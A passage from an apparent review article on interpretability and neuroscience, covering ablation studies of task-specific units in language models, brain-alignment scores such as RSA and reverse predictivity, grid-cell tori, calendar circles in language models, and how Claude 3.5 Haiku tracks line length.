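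The ablation test replaced the activations of one task's units while the model worked on a different task. The new values came from the alternative version of that second task, so they pushed the model towards the wrong answer. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points when the two tasks were of the same kind and by 2.5 when they weren't.

| Kind of task | Overlap, same kind | Overlap, other kinds | Accuracy lost, same kind | Accuracy lost, other kinds |
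|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 points | 0.5 points |
| Formal reasoning | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 points | 3.0 points |
| Physical intuition | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 points | 4.1 points |
| Reasoning about people | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 points | 2.0 points |

The difference in accuracy was significant for every kind except reasoning about people (p = 0.074).

This is much better evidence of specialization than a comparison with random units, because each set serves as a control for the others. But "module" is a strong word for these sets. If two tasks each have 1,000 units, an index of 12.9 per cent means they share 229, so more than three-quarters of each task's units are not shared with the other. An index of 3.0 per cent means they share 58, when two random sets of that size would share about one, so even tasks of different kinds overlap far more than chance would predict.

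The separation also depends on selecting only the highest-scoring units. With the top 5 per cent, overlap was 14.1 per cent for tasks of the same kind and 10.2 per cent for tasks of different kinds.

The misleading replacement values account for much of the large deficits. When Han and colleagues instead set the units to zero in Qwen2.5-32B, the loss on tasks of the same kind shrank from 32.9 to 6.2 points for formal reasoning and from 19.6 to 8.5 for language. These losses were still several times those on the other tasks, so the dissociation holds, but the units are less essential than the headline figure suggests.

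Tasks of the same kind also share vocabulary, which might explain why they share units. Han and colleagues controlled for how similar the prompts were in meaning and found that tasks of the same kind still overlapped more. With their best measure of similarity, the remaining effect was about a third as large as with most of the others, so similar wording probably accounts for part of the result. They also tested GPT-2, which can represent words about people and objects but can't do the reasoning tasks. It separated language from everything else, but not the three kinds of reasoning from each other.

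Neither check accounts for the answers. The scores come from the last token of the prompt, just before the model responds, and the answer to most arithmetic tasks is a number. Some of the shared units may therefore help produce numbers without helping to calculate them.

### Why the two studies disagree

AlKhamissi and colleagues found reasoning units in a minority of models, while Han and colleagues later found the same broad pattern in all six models they tested. AlKhamissi and colleagues used models with at most 13 billion parameters, and some scored barely above chance on the mathematics test, so their accuracy had little room to fall. Han and colleagues used only tasks on which a model got both versions right at least 60 per cent of the time.

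Model size can't be the whole reason, though, because Jamaa and colleagues still got poor results with the old localizers on models of up to 90 billion parameters. How the units are chosen probably matters more. A unit can respond differently to hard and easy sums without affecting the answer, and attribution patching gives such a unit a score near zero.

The studies' results for language also differ. Disabling the language units left models unable to do any verbal task in the first study, but lowered scores on the other kinds of task by less than half a point in the second. The second study replaced the values of a tenth as many units, as a share of the total, and took the new values from an equally grammatical sentence, so the model could still read the question. That explains only part of the difference, since zeroing the same units in Qwen2.5-32B lowered scores on the other tasks by only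 0.7 points.

The units that Han and colleagues found may handle grammatical choices, such as "is" or "are", rather than enable a model to read at all. *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (2023) describes the human language network as supporting formal linguistic competence, which is knowledge of a language's rules and patterns. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) looked for a counterpart in five models and found little overlap between the sets of units used for different formal language tasks. The units for one formal task could still perform another formal task better than a reasoning task, so the formal tasks may share some mechanism, but the paper did not find a single language network.

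### Localizing features instead of units

A unit may be the wrong thing to localize. Many units are polysemantic, so ablating one removes several functions at once. The units in the study by AlKhamissi and colleagues are also coordinates of the residual stream, so a rotation that leaves the model's output unchanged would change which units are identified as language units.

The features of a sparse autoencoder avoid this second problem. A feature's activation depends on a weighted sum of the coordinates, $w\cdot x$. If a rotation $Q$ turns the activations $x$ into $Qx$, then the weights $Qw$ give

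$$(Qw)\cdot(Qx)=w\cdot x,$$

and the feature responds as before.

In *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) localized groups of features in Gemma 2 2B. They gave the model a prompt, such as a question about China's capital, and kept the five most active features at each token in each layer. They linked features in neighbouring layers if their activations across the prompt correlated above 0.9, and dropped any feature active on more than 1 per cent of ordinary text. They treated the remaining connected groups as candidate modules.

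Co-activation in a short prompt is weak evidence by itself. Two features with activations of (0, 0, 5, 0) and (0, 0, 3, 0) over four tokens correlate perfectly just because both respond to the third token. Most of the evidence therefore has to come from the interventions.

Deng and colleagues suppressed one group and amplified another. With the China group suppressed and the Nigeria group amplified, a question about China's capital should produce "Abuja". This is a more demanding test than ablation, because general damage could easily stop the model from saying "Beijing" but is unlikely to make it name Nigeria's capital. They could also change the relation, turning a question about a capital into one about a language, or change both at once.

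| Successful changes | Country facts | Translation | Verb forms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept (China to Nigeria) | 96% | 75% | 48% |
| Relation (capital to language) | 93% | 98% | 23% |
| Both | 90% | 64% | 19% |

For country facts, using only the most influential feature from each group gave 83, 83 and 75 per cent. A concept therefore seems to be spread over several features, though changing a whole group is also a larger intervention than changing one.

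Most groups were fairly specific. Suppressing the groups for one country or fact left the model's answers about the others almost perfect. The groups for verbs were less specific, and suppressing them cut accuracy on country facts from 100 to 73 per cent.

The method still needs human judgement. Deng and colleagues chose which groups of features stood for which concept, partly by watching how the output changed when they removed a group. They then tested the groups on prompts that were worded differently but used the same countries and words. Automatic descriptions of the features weren't reliable enough to replace human judgement, since no feature in the groups for Spain had a description that mentioned Spain.

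## Scoring networks by how well they match the brain

Researchers compute an alignment score by showing an animal and a network the same pictures and measuring how closely the network's activations match the activity of the animal's neurons. If the match were close enough, what neuroscientists know about a brain region might help interpret the network layer that resembles it.

### How the scores work

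Most scores come from regression, which gives the measure called linear predictivity. (On this measure the TDANN looked no different from networks without a spatial loss.)

1. Record a neuron's responses to a set of pictures, and one network layer's activations for the same pictures.
2. Using most of the pictures, find the weighted sum of activations that comes closest to the neuron's responses.
3. Predict the responses to the remaining pictures and correlate the predictions with the recordings.
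4. Divide the correlation by a measure of how reliable the recordings are, since no model can predict noise. Square the result to get the share of variance explained.
5. Average over neurons.

Kostousov, Kaushik and Laschowski (2026) scored networks this way in *Bidirectional Representational Alignment Between Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*. They used data from 168 sites in macaque IT and 3,200 pictures, and averaged each site's responses over 50 presentations. If a site's correlation is 0.63 and the reliability term is 0.9, the corrected correlation is 0.7 and the network explains 49 per cent of the variance.

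A layer often has more units than there are pictures, so an unrestricted fit could reproduce any set of responses. The usual safeguard is ridge regression, which penalizes large weights. For a neuron with response $y_p$ to picture $p$, and activations $x_p$, it chooses the weights $w$ that minimize

$$\sum_p (y_p-w\cdot x_p)^2+\lambda\|w\|^2.$$

RSA fits no weights and correlates the two RDMs, so it can disagree completely with regression. Suppose an experimenter has recorded only one neuron, and it responds at 4 to the cat, 1 to the dog and 1 to the truck, like unit 1 in the two-unit example. Regression gives unit 1 a weight of 1 and unit 2 a weight of 0, and the score is perfect. RSA has to include unit 2, so it compares the neuron's distances of 3, 3 and 0 with the network's distances of 3, 5 and 4, and their correlation is 0.

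Regression can therefore ignore network features that don't help predict the neurons' responses. RSA takes all the features into account, but it ignores rotations and therefore the tuning of single units. It also discards the average level of activity, which Taylor and Kriegeskorte propose restoring with "framed RSA", described in a talk abstract in the Vision Sciences Society's *Theory* (2025). Framed RSA adds two reference patterns to the RDM, one with every response at zero and one with every response equal. It identified brain regions and network layers more accurately than existing versions of RSA.

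With either method, the experimenter also has to choose a layer. *How well do models of visual cortex generalize to out of distribution samples?* points out that the standard procedure assumes one layer corresponds to one brain area, although modern networks have many more layers than the visual pathway has known areas.

### Half the variance

Two studies from 2014 founded this approach. Yamins and colleagues found that networks that were better at categorizing objects also predicted IT neurons better, although they had not been trained on neural data. Their best network explained about half the variance in the neurons' responses. Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte used RSA to compare 37 models with IT responses to the 92 pictures from the earlier comparison of monkeys and people. A deep network trained on category labels came closest. In 2018 Martin Schrimpf and colleagues introduced Brain-Score,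 which ranks networks by combining tests on several visual areas and on behaviour.

Better networks have not kept becoming better models of the brain, although these results suggested they would. According to Mineault (2026), in *Platonic Representations in visual cortex*, networks still account for only about half the variance of IT neurons, much as they did ten years ago. *Dynamic Object Processing in Macaque IT Cortex* reports a similar figure for moving pictures, about 51 per cent for the early part of the response.

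Very different networks also get nearly the same score. In *A large-scale examination of inductive biases* (2024), Conwell and colleagues compared 224 models and found that convolutional networks and transformers predicted brain activity almost equally well when other factors were held constant. Training images made the most difference. Since the models' representations clearly varied, the researchers suspected that the standard methods of linking models to brains were too flexible.

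In *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream* (2024), Gokce and Schrimpf tested whether scaling up models improves their match to the brain. They trained more than 600 models from scratch under controlled conditions, varying the number of parameters and the amount of data, and scored how well each one matched four visual areas and behaviour. Behavioural alignment kept rising with scale, and their fitted curves predict near-perfect alignment in very large models. Neural alignment rose at first and then levelled off.

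Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025) found that the match to high-level visual neurons eventually declines, rather than levelling off, as networks become more accurate. Mineault reports that networks that name the object in a picture correctly more than about 70 per cent of the time explain less of the variance in these neurons' responses than less accurate networks do. They also match human judgements less well, which seems to contradict Gokce and Schrimpf. The studies may not conflict, because there are many ways to compare a network's judgements with a person's, and Gokce and Schrimpf trained their networks under controlled conditions, which rules out differences that a comparison of existing networks would include. Both studies found that greater accuracy eventually stops improving the match to neurons.

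Gokce and Schrimpf found that a network's choices can become more like people's while its activations get no closer to those in IT, so an interpreter can't safely infer its internals from behaviour.

A network's score means little without knowing how well one brain predicts another. A network that explained 50 per cent of the variance in a monkey's neurons would be nearly as good as a second monkey if that monkey's neurons explained 60 per cent, but far behind if they explained 90 per cent. *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* (2025) proposes making this comparison the standard, so that a model passes only if its activity differs from a brain's no more than brains differ from one another.

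The recordings are also limited because most come from animals passively viewing images. Fide, Muzellec and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Driven Recurrent Demands Reduce ANN Alignment with Primate IT*, showed two macaques the same 1,320 pictures during passive viewing and during an object discrimination task. The 38 networks they tested predicted IT responses slightly but reliably better during passive viewing than during the task, even though the networks were trained to recognize objects. The difference was larger late in the response, from 170 to 200 milliseconds, when signals have had time to return from other areas.

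### Predicting the network from the neurons

One way to make the test stricter is to run it in reverse and predict the network's units from the neurons, because regression in the usual direction can ignore surplus units. In the example with one neuron, the neuron predicts unit 1 perfectly. Unit 2's activations are 6, 6 and 2, but the neuron responds identically to the dog and the truck, so the best prediction is 6, 4 and 4. That explains 25 per cent of unit 2's variance. The average over the two units is 62.5 per cent, compared with 100 per cent in the usual direction.

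Muzellec and Kar applied this test to macaque IT in *Reverse Predictivity* (2025), which *Nature Machine Intelligence* published in March 2026. An earlier Vision Sciences Society abstract describes recordings from 288 sites in two monkeys as they viewed 1,320 pictures of ten kinds of object. The researchers also used 300 more pictures that showed the same objects as outlines, drawings and other artistic variations, according to York University's *Rethinking brain-like artificial intelligence* (2026).

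Networks that explained about half the variance in the neurons often contained units that the neurons could not predict. Muzellec and Kar attribute these units to "biologically inaccessible dimensions". They also tested whether the mismatch could arise because they recorded only 288 sites in IT, which might leave out neurons that carry the missing information. They predicted one monkey's neurons from the other's and found that the mapping worked equally well in both directions, so a small sample alone doesn't make prediction work better in one direction than the other.

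This is a good control, but "inaccessible" is a strong word. The test measures only what a weighted sum of the recorded sites can predict for pictures of ten kinds of object. IT might carry some of the missing information in a form that a weighted sum can't extract, or in activity too weak to show up in either monkey's recordings.

Units that can be predicted well from neurons, which Muzellec and Kar call common units, also predict behaviour better. In the earlier abstract, the best-predicted tenth of units matched the object confusions of macaques and 80 people better than the worst-predicted tenth did. This held in AlexNet, two other convolutional networks and a vision transformer.

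Some changes that improve the usual score make the reverse score worse. The examples in Muzellec's talk abstract, *Reverse Predictivity at CIAN Postdoctoral Seminar*, are training for a single task and greater capacity. The abstract also cites work by Ziaee and colleagues in which training on several behaviourally meaningful objectives improved both scores.

Kostousov and colleagues changed the geometry directly by training image networks with a penalty that pushed $\alpha$, which sets how steeply variance falls across principal components, towards a chosen value. In many networks the variance along the $i$th component falls roughly as $i^{-\alpha}$, so the tenth component has a tenth of the variance of the first when $\alpha=1$ and about a thirtieth when $\alpha=1.5$. In the networks with the steepest fall, neurons explained 29 per cent of the variance in the units, up from 12 per cent without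 the penalty.

They combined the forward score $F$ and the reverse score $R$ into one number,

$$\frac{2FR}{F+R},$$

which rose from about 20 to 31 per cent. With $R$ at 29, a combined score of 31 implies an $F$ of about 33. Working back in the same way from the starting figures gives an $F$ somewhere around half or more, so the loss in forward predictivity looks larger than the "modest" reduction that Kostousov and colleagues describe.

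The experiment shows that reverse predictivity depends on geometry, but a higher score needn't mean a more brain-like network. A steeper fall concentrates the variance in fewer directions, leaving less that the neurons could fail to predict. Deleting unit 2 from the two-unit network would raise its reverse score from 62.5 to 100 per cent. The reverse score was highest when $\alpha$ was between 1.2 and 1.6, a steeper fall than the $\alpha$ of about 1 that Mineault cites for V1 in mice and macaques.

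### Driving neurons to a chosen rate

Another strict test is to use a network to produce pictures that will make a neuron fire at a particular rate. *Parametric Neural Control Differentiates Top Neural Network Models of Primate Visual Cortex* (Kempner Institute, 2026) describes how Jacob Prince, Binxu Wang and colleagues did this for 11 firing rates, some far beyond a neuron's normal range. Their earlier case study, *Parametric control along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences* (2025), compared a convolutional network, ResNet-50, with a version given adversarial training, in which the pictures include small changes designed to fool the network.

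1. Record from face patches in a macaque's IT while it views natural photographs.
2. For each recording site, fit a regression from each network's activations to the responses, using 800 photographs.
3. Start from ten new photographs. Alter each one in small steps, following the network's own gradients, to make 11 versions that the fitted model predicts will raise, maintain or lower the response by set amounts.
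4. Show the altered pictures to the monkey the next day and correlate the predicted responses with the measured ones.

Both networks had predicted responses to ordinary photographs about equally well. The table gives the average correlation between predicted and measured responses to the altered pictures, at five sites in each animal.

| | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| First monkey | 0.47 | 0.86 |
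| Second monkey | 0.31 | 0.71 |

The pictures also suggested why, since the adversarially trained network changed the contours of faces, while the ordinary one changed textures such as hair and fur. Prince and colleagues then made pictures for which one network predicted strong firing and the other predicted suppression. Only the adversarially trained network's predictions correlated positively with the neurons' responses. Kriegeskorte Lab's *New Publication* (2026) announces a review by Golan, Schütt and Kriegeskorte that recommends such "controversial stimuli" for distinguishing between models that fit existing data equally well.

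Wang (2025), in *SfN 2025 Nanosymposium*, extends the result beyond one pair of networks in a larger stage of the project, with five macaques, ten networks and recordings from V3, V4 and IT. Most of the networks had similar prediction scores but altered the pictures in different ways. Pictures altered by adversarially trained versions of ResNet and a vision transformer consistently changed the neurons' responses as intended.

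*A Regression Theory of Dissociation between Brain Prediction and Control* (Wang, Prince and colleagues, 2026) explains how a model can predict brain responses well but control them poorly. The model predicts the response to a natural picture from the weighted sum of its features, $w\cdot x$, while control involves changing the picture in the direction of the weights $w$. If a feature $x_2$ hardly varies among natural pictures, an error in its weight hardly affects prediction but can dominate the direction of $w$.

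For example, suppose a neuron's response equals $x_1$, but a regression model wrongly fits it as $x_1+3x_2$. Among natural pictures, $x_1$ has a variance of 1 and $x_2$ has a variance of 0.01. The squared correlation between prediction and response is $1/(1+9\times0.01)$, so the model explains 92 per cent of the variance. To raise the response by 10, an experimenter using the model changes the picture along the model's weights, adding 1 to $x_1$ and 3 to $x_2$. The model predicts a rise of $1+3\times3=10$, but the neuron's response rises by only 1.

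According to Wang and colleagues, the troublesome directions in real networks correspond to fine detail in the picture, which contributes little variance. Their theory also explains why, in the experiments, some networks whose own pictures failed to drive neurons could still predict which of another network's pictures would. Pictures from a better-aligned network stay closer to natural ones, where the faulty weights have little effect.

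Some attempts at control succeed. *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations* (2025) reports that current models can design subtle changes to pictures that shift the activity of chosen IT neurons. Successful control is better evidence about tuning than a prediction score, because the altered pictures push the model along the directions that matter for its predictions.

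### Which measures tell networks apart

If networks with different designs get the same score, the measure may be at fault. *Measuring the Measures* (Wu, Saha and colleagues, 2025) tested four measures on 35 image networks without using brain data. It sorted the networks into six families by architecture and by whether they were trained with labels, then measured how much more similar networks were within a family than between families. It expressed the difference as a $d'$, as in the face-cell experiments.

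| Measure | What it allows | $d'$ | Silhouette score |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSA | Compares distances, fits nothing | 3.95 | 0.56 |
| Soft matching | Pairs up units, splitting them where numbers differ | 3.59 | 0.29 |
| Procrustes | One rotation or reflection | 3.03 | 0.21 |
| Linear predictivity | Any weighted sums | 2.02 | 0.13 |

The silhouette score measures whether each network is closer to its own family than to another. It is 1 for perfect grouping and 0 for networks on the border between families. Linear predictivity, which most brain scores use, ranked last on both.

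Wu and colleagues conclude that stricter measures separate families better. This holds for the three measures that fit a mapping, but less clearly for RSA, which separated the families best even though it ignores rotations. Procrustes (the rotation used in hyperalignment) also ignores them, while soft matching does not. The test assumes, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge, that families should differ. If two architectures had learned the same representation, a measure that showed no difference between them would be right.

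The geometry of a network may also help predict its brain score. In another Vision Sciences Society abstract, Conwell and Bonner tested how well 21 geometric measures predicted the match between more than 1,200 networks and human visual cortex. The best predictor was a signal-to-noise ratio for the clouds of activity patterns that different categories evoke. It predicted the match better than effective dimensionality or accuracy at naming objects did.

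### Convergence and its critics

The Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Huh, Cheung, Wang and Isola proposed in 2024, underlies the interest in brain scores. It holds that networks trained on large and varied data tend to converge on the same representation. If there is only one world to represent, a dense enough sample of it may determine a single geometry. Huh and colleagues speculated that the brain's visual representations also have this geometry.

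There is evidence for some convergence. Mineault cites work that aligned the representations of a text network and an image network without any matched pairs of text and images. AlphaGalileo (2025) reports a study by Adrien Doerig and colleagues in which language models predicted human brain responses to visual scenes. This needn't mean that visual cortex works with anything like language, because a description and a photograph of a kitchen share much information about what is in it. But a match based on that shared information is roughly what we would expect under the hypothesis, in which the shared structure comes from the world.

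Critics, including some writing in 2026, argue that the principle does not always hold. The brain scores are also hard to reconcile with it. If greater scale led networks towards the brain's representation, neural alignment should have kept rising in Gokce and Schrimpf's models, and the most accurate networks should not fit IT worse. A defender could reply that image networks still train on a narrow range of labelled photographs, and that Conwell and colleagues found that training data mattered most. But Gokce and Schrimpf's curves offer little evidence that more data of the present kind would help.

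In November 2026 the *Journal of Neuroscience* published a debate between Bing Wen Brunton and Patrick Mineault on a related question. The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026) describes the issue as whether AI models that predict brain activity will also help explain the brain, and whether an explanation requires modelling the body. A new kind of model, trained on brain recordings, prompted the debate. Several teams are betting tens of millions of dollars that such models will keep improving with more data, as language models did.

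Mineault treats convergence as the default, so "divergence between capable neural networks and brains becomes a central object of study". On this view, a network that predicts brain activity well is useful because it accounts for what any capable system would share, and the remaining mismatch points to what is peculiar to brains. If networks and brains converged completely, neuroscientists could just wait for better AI models, but Mineault thinks the gaps show that there is still work to do.

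Prediction can succeed without revealing any mechanism, which is the case against relying on it. The Transmitter's *Trading places* argues that researchers must measure and manipulate a system's parts to learn which relations still hold after an intervention, and that neither Brain-Score nor models trained on recordings can replace that work. The control experiments support this, because networks with equal scores made different predictions when experimenters changed the pictures.

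An animal's movements determine much of what it sees next, but a model fitted to data from a still animal looking at pictures doesn't include that feedback. Fide and colleagues found a weaker fit during a task than during passive viewing, which shows that passive viewing leaves something out. Both conditions used the same pictures on a screen, so the result doesn't show that the missing part is the body.

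### A few shared dimensions and many unshared ones

Chen and Bonner (2025) found a small set of dimensions that networks share with one another, whatever their architecture or starting weights, and with the brain. Muzellec and Kar found many units with no counterpart in IT. Mineault suggests that both are right, because Chen and Bonner's methods (principal components and RSA) give most weight to directions with high variance.

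A network of 100 independent units shows how large this effect can be. Suppose ten units have a variance of 10 each and correspond exactly to ten neurons. The other 90 have a variance of 1 each and correspond to nothing in the brain. The neurons predict those ten units perfectly and the rest not at all, so the average reverse score is 10 per cent.

RSA gives a very different answer. If the activations are normally distributed, each unit's contribution to the variation in squared distances is proportional to the square of its variance. The shared units contribute $10\times10^2=1{,}000$ and the others $90\times1^2=90$. The correlation between the network's RDM and the brain's is therefore

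$$\sqrt{\frac{1000}{1000+90}}\approx0.96.$$

The geometries look almost identical even though nine-tenths of the units have no match in the brain. This can happen because distances depend mostly on whatever varies most, while an average over units counts every unit equally.

Low-variance dimensions can still matter to the network, because a later layer can multiply a weak signal by a large weight. One interpretation Mineault offers is that many of the unshared dimensions are brittle features, which help a network classify its training pictures but fail when a picture changes slightly. Adversarial training should discourage such features, and Muzellec and Kar found higher reverse predictivity in adversarially trained networks. In a quite different test, Prince and colleagues found that adversarial training also gave better control of neurons.

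### Linking language features to regions of cortex

Most brain scores describe a whole layer. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Map Brain-LLM Alignment onto Cortical Semantic Topography*, looked for the features within a layer that produce the match. They trained sparse autoencoders on every fourth layer of two language models, GPT-2 XL and Llama-3.1-8B, which gave 16,000 to 32,000 features per layer. GPT-4 sorted the features into types such as semantic, syntactic and lexical. Two people checked 500 features per layer and moved 11 per cent of those labelled semantic to another type.

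Guo and colleagues then used the features to predict brain scans of eight people who each listened to about six hours of stories. The semantic features alone reached 94 per cent of the best performance, well above random features with the same total variance. But the correlation with the scans was a modest 0.285, or 8 per cent of the variance in a noisy signal.

For their more original test, they used three earlier lines of brain research to predict, before looking at the results, where in the brain five kinds of meaning should matter most.

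| Kind of meaning | Predicted regions |
|---|---|
| Concrete things and animals | Posterior temporal, angular gyrus |
| Events | Posterior temporal, inferior frontal |
| Emotion | Anterior temporal, dorsomedial prefrontal |
| Social and mental life | Inferior frontal, anterior temporal |
| Space and location | Angular gyrus, posterior temporal |

The predicted and observed patterns had a rank correlation of 0.72. Making the predictions in advance is a strength, as it was for Bao's map of object space, but the predictions are coarse. Concrete things and locations have the same two primary regions, so the test can't distinguish those kinds of feature by primary region.

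The map in this study is of the listeners' brains, and the features have no positions in the language models. An interpreter can use the match to check feature labels. If features labelled "emotion" best predict the regions that earlier studies linked to emotion, the label probably describes something real about the text that activates them. The match is not evidence that the language model uses those features to choose its words. Guo and colleagues replaced groups of features with their average values, but they measured the effect on brain prediction, not on the model's output. They describe the results as consistent with a causal role, not proof of one.

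### From a score to a network's internals

A high regression score supports only the conclusion that some weighted sum of a layer's units follows the recorded responses across pictures like the ones tested. An interpreter can infer that the information is present in a form a linear decoder can read, but not which units, if any, carry it the way the brain does.

*Category selectivity observed in the human brain* (2026) found that a network's category-selective units were neither necessary nor sufficient for predicting the brain's face, body and place regions. It tested this by fitting the regression with all of those units removed, and by fitting it with those units alone. The units also lacked the stable response profiles of the brain regions, so a unit and a region that are both called "face-selective" can be tuned quite differently.

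A high RSA score supports the claim that the largest differences among a layer's activity patterns resemble those in the brain, but it provides little evidence about low-variance directions. A low score doesn't prove that two systems compute different things, because networks with the same function can have different geometries.

Reverse predictivity is more useful for choosing what to study because it scores each unit separately. Common units are reasonable candidates for the part of a network that works somewhat like IT, especially since they predict behaviour better. But this is only a correlation. To test whether the network relies on common units, researchers would have to ablate them and, separately, unshared units with the same typical activation and variance, then compare the damage. If the unshared units mattered as much, describing the network by its resemblance to the brain would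 leave out much of how it reaches its answers.

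## Circular and curved representations in brains and language models

When a quantity in the input varies smoothly, the activity patterns it evokes usually form a curve or a surface, which researchers call a manifold. Like an RDM, a manifold doesn't depend on where the neurons or units lie, so the idea applies to both a rat's brain and a transformer. A shape in a plot is weak evidence about how either one works. The evidence is convincing when researchers predicted the shape before they saw it, or when they moved the activity along it and behaviour changed as they expected.

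### Grid cells and the torus

Grid cells are neurons in the medial entorhinal cortex, a part of the brain involved in navigation. Each one fires when the animal is at any of many places in a room, which form a hexagonal lattice across the floor. The cells come in groups called modules. Within a module, as *Hexagons all the way down* describes, the lattices have the same spacing and orientation and differ only by a shift.

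The leading theory of grid cells is that each module is a continuous attractor network. A simpler example of such a network is a model of the neurons that represent the direction an animal is facing. In the model, the neurons are arranged in a ring by preferred direction, and each one excites its neighbours and suppresses the rest. Activity settles into a single bump, and signals about turning move the bump around the ring. The connections allow no other stable pattern, so the stable patterns form a ring whatever the animal is sensing.

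For position on a floor, the theory replaces the ring with a sheet whose opposite edges are joined, forming a torus, the surface of a doughnut. As the rat walks, the bump moves off one edge and comes back at the opposite one, so each cell fires again at regular intervals. The theory therefore predicted that the activity of a whole module would lie on a torus, years before anyone could record enough grid cells at once to check.

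In *Toroidal topology of population activity in grid cells*, Gardner, Hermansen and colleagues (2022) recorded 7,671 neurons in three rats and identified six modules, with 65 to 149 suitable grid cells in each. They used persistent cohomology to count the holes in a module's activity and so find its shape.

1. Treat the module's activity at each moment as a point, and reduce the points to six principal components.
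2. Put a ball around every point and gradually increase the radius of all the balls.
3. Note the radius at which each hole in the merged balls appears and the radius at which it fills in.
4. Compare the longest-lasting holes with those in 1,000 shuffled versions of the data.

Suppose the data are seven points, evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, with a ball growing around each point. Neighbouring points are 0.87 apart, so the balls meet when their radius reaches 0.43. They then enclose a hole, which fills in when the radius reaches 1. A hole that lasts this long suggests a circle. A torus should give one connected piece, two circular holes (one around the ring and one around the tube) and one enclosed cavity. All six modules had this combination while the rats explored an open floor.

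The torus follows almost directly from the lattices that physiologists already knew about. If every cell's firing repeats at the same intervals within a module, the pattern across the module must repeat too. Gardner and colleagues also point out that feedforward models, in which grid cells get their tuning from their inputs instead of from one another, can produce a torus.

If connections among the cells hold the activity on the torus, it should stay there during sleep, when the rat isn't moving through a room. The torus appeared in five of the six modules during rapid-eye-movement sleep and in four during slow-wave sleep. Cells also kept roughly the same positions on it between running and slow-wave sleep. A cell's preferred position moved by about 30 degrees on average, compared with 136 degrees when the researchers shuffled the cells. According to Gardner and colleagues, only the attractor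 models predict this.

The theory had specified the shape in advance, so the researchers couldn't try many shapes and report whichever one fitted. They could also use the theory to decide which further conditions to test. *Uncovering 2-D toroidal representations in grid cell ensemble activity during 1-D behavior* has since reported the torus in mice running on a wheel with their heads fixed. But *The role of oscillations in grid cells' toroidal topology* (di Sarra, Jha and Roudi, 2025) found that rhythmic fluctuations in neural activity play a key role in making the torus appear, so the test may be detecting the timing of the cells' activity as well as their lattices.

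The sheet in the theory orders cells by the places where they fire, so the torus does not show where they lie in the cortex. Gardner and colleagues leave open whether the real wiring has a geometric arrangement or emerges from random connections through learning. The hole-counting method would also work on an ordinary network.

### Circles for days and months

Much interpretability research assumes that a network represents each concept as a single direction in activation space. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) looked for features that need at least two dimensions. Something described by two numbers could still be two separate features, as with latitude and longitude, so they called a feature irreducible if no rotation splits it into parts that are statistically independent or never active together.

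Engels and colleagues searched with sparse autoencoders. An autoencoder tends to cover a circle with many features that point in similar directions, each representing a short arc. The researchers therefore grouped features by direction, rebuilt the network's activations from one group at a time, and examined the principal components. In GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, they found circles on which the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century lay in order. The groups for days, months and years ranked 9th, 28th and 15th out of 1,000 on a score for irreducibility. Mistral 7B, a larger model, also had circles for days and months.

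Calendar problems such as "Two days from Monday is" test whether models use the circles. There are 49 combinations for days and 144 for months.

| Model | Days correct | Months correct |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 of 49 | 143 of 144 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 of 49 | 125 of 144 |
| GPT-2 | 8 of 49 | 10 of 144 |

Guessing would give about 7 and 12 correct answers. GPT-2 has both circles but can't do either task, so finding a circle in a model doesn't show that the model can use it for arithmetic.

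Engels and colleagues intervened on the two models that could do the tasks. They fitted a probe that maps the activations at the word "Monday" to a point on a circle, replaced that point with the one for another day, and set everything else in the activations to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as copying in the whole layer's activations from a prompt with the other day. They also tried points at various distances from the centre, and Mistral's answers suggest that the angle encodes the day.

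These models read the day from the circle, but later work found that a closely related model does calendar arithmetic by ordinary addition rather than by turning the circle. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) studied how Llama-3.1-8B answers questions like "what month is six months after August?". August is the eighth month, so the model computes 6 + 8 = 14, then converts 14 into February.

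The evidence comes from two patching experiments at layer 18. When Feucht and colleagues copied the relevant activations from the August question into a plain addition problem, the model tended to answer 14 and never answered with a month. The patch worked in over 60 per cent of cases, including some where the model answered 114, which they counted as a match. Copying from 6 + 8 into a question about months produced February. In that layer, 28 feed-forward units, 0.2 per cent of the total, perform most of the addition. Zeroing them cut accuracy on addition from 95 to 24 per cent.

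These units do use circles, but with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, which suit decimal numbers, rather than 7 or 12. The model adds at the last word of the question, where no circle of months or days was reliably detectable until layers 22 to 25, after the sum was done. The calendar circle represents the input and later the output. The intervention by Engels and colleagues correctly identified what the circle represents, but it couldn't show what the model does with that information next.

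### How Claude 3.5 Haiku tracks the length of a line

The most complete account of how a language model uses a curved representation concerns predicting line breaks. Old emails, source code and court rulings often have lines of a fixed maximum width, so a model trained on them needs to predict a line break whenever the next word won't fit. The model receives only a list of tokens, with no view of the page's edge and no record of how many characters each token contains.

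Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, worked out how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, predicts line breaks. In their main example, lines hold at most 50 characters and the current line has 42. The next word is "aluminum", which with its space would bring the line to 51, so a line break should come first. If the next word were "tin", the line would reach only 46 and no break would be needed.

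Gurnee and colleagues began with learned features, much like those of a sparse autoencoder, and found ten that respond to the number of characters so far. One is active from about 35 to 55 characters, another from 45 to 65, and the ranges widen as the count grows. They compare these features to place cells, neurons that fire when an animal is in a particular spot. They then averaged the residual stream after an early layer for each count from 1 to 150. The averages form a twisting curve, and six principal components capture 95 per cent of their variance.

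Haiku stores the count along a curve, even though a linear decoder could predict it almost perfectly, with an $R^2$ of 0.985. If 150 counts were placed along a straight line, either the activations at one end would have to be very large or neighbouring counts would be hard to tell apart. A curve can keep neighbouring counts well separated with activations of similar size.

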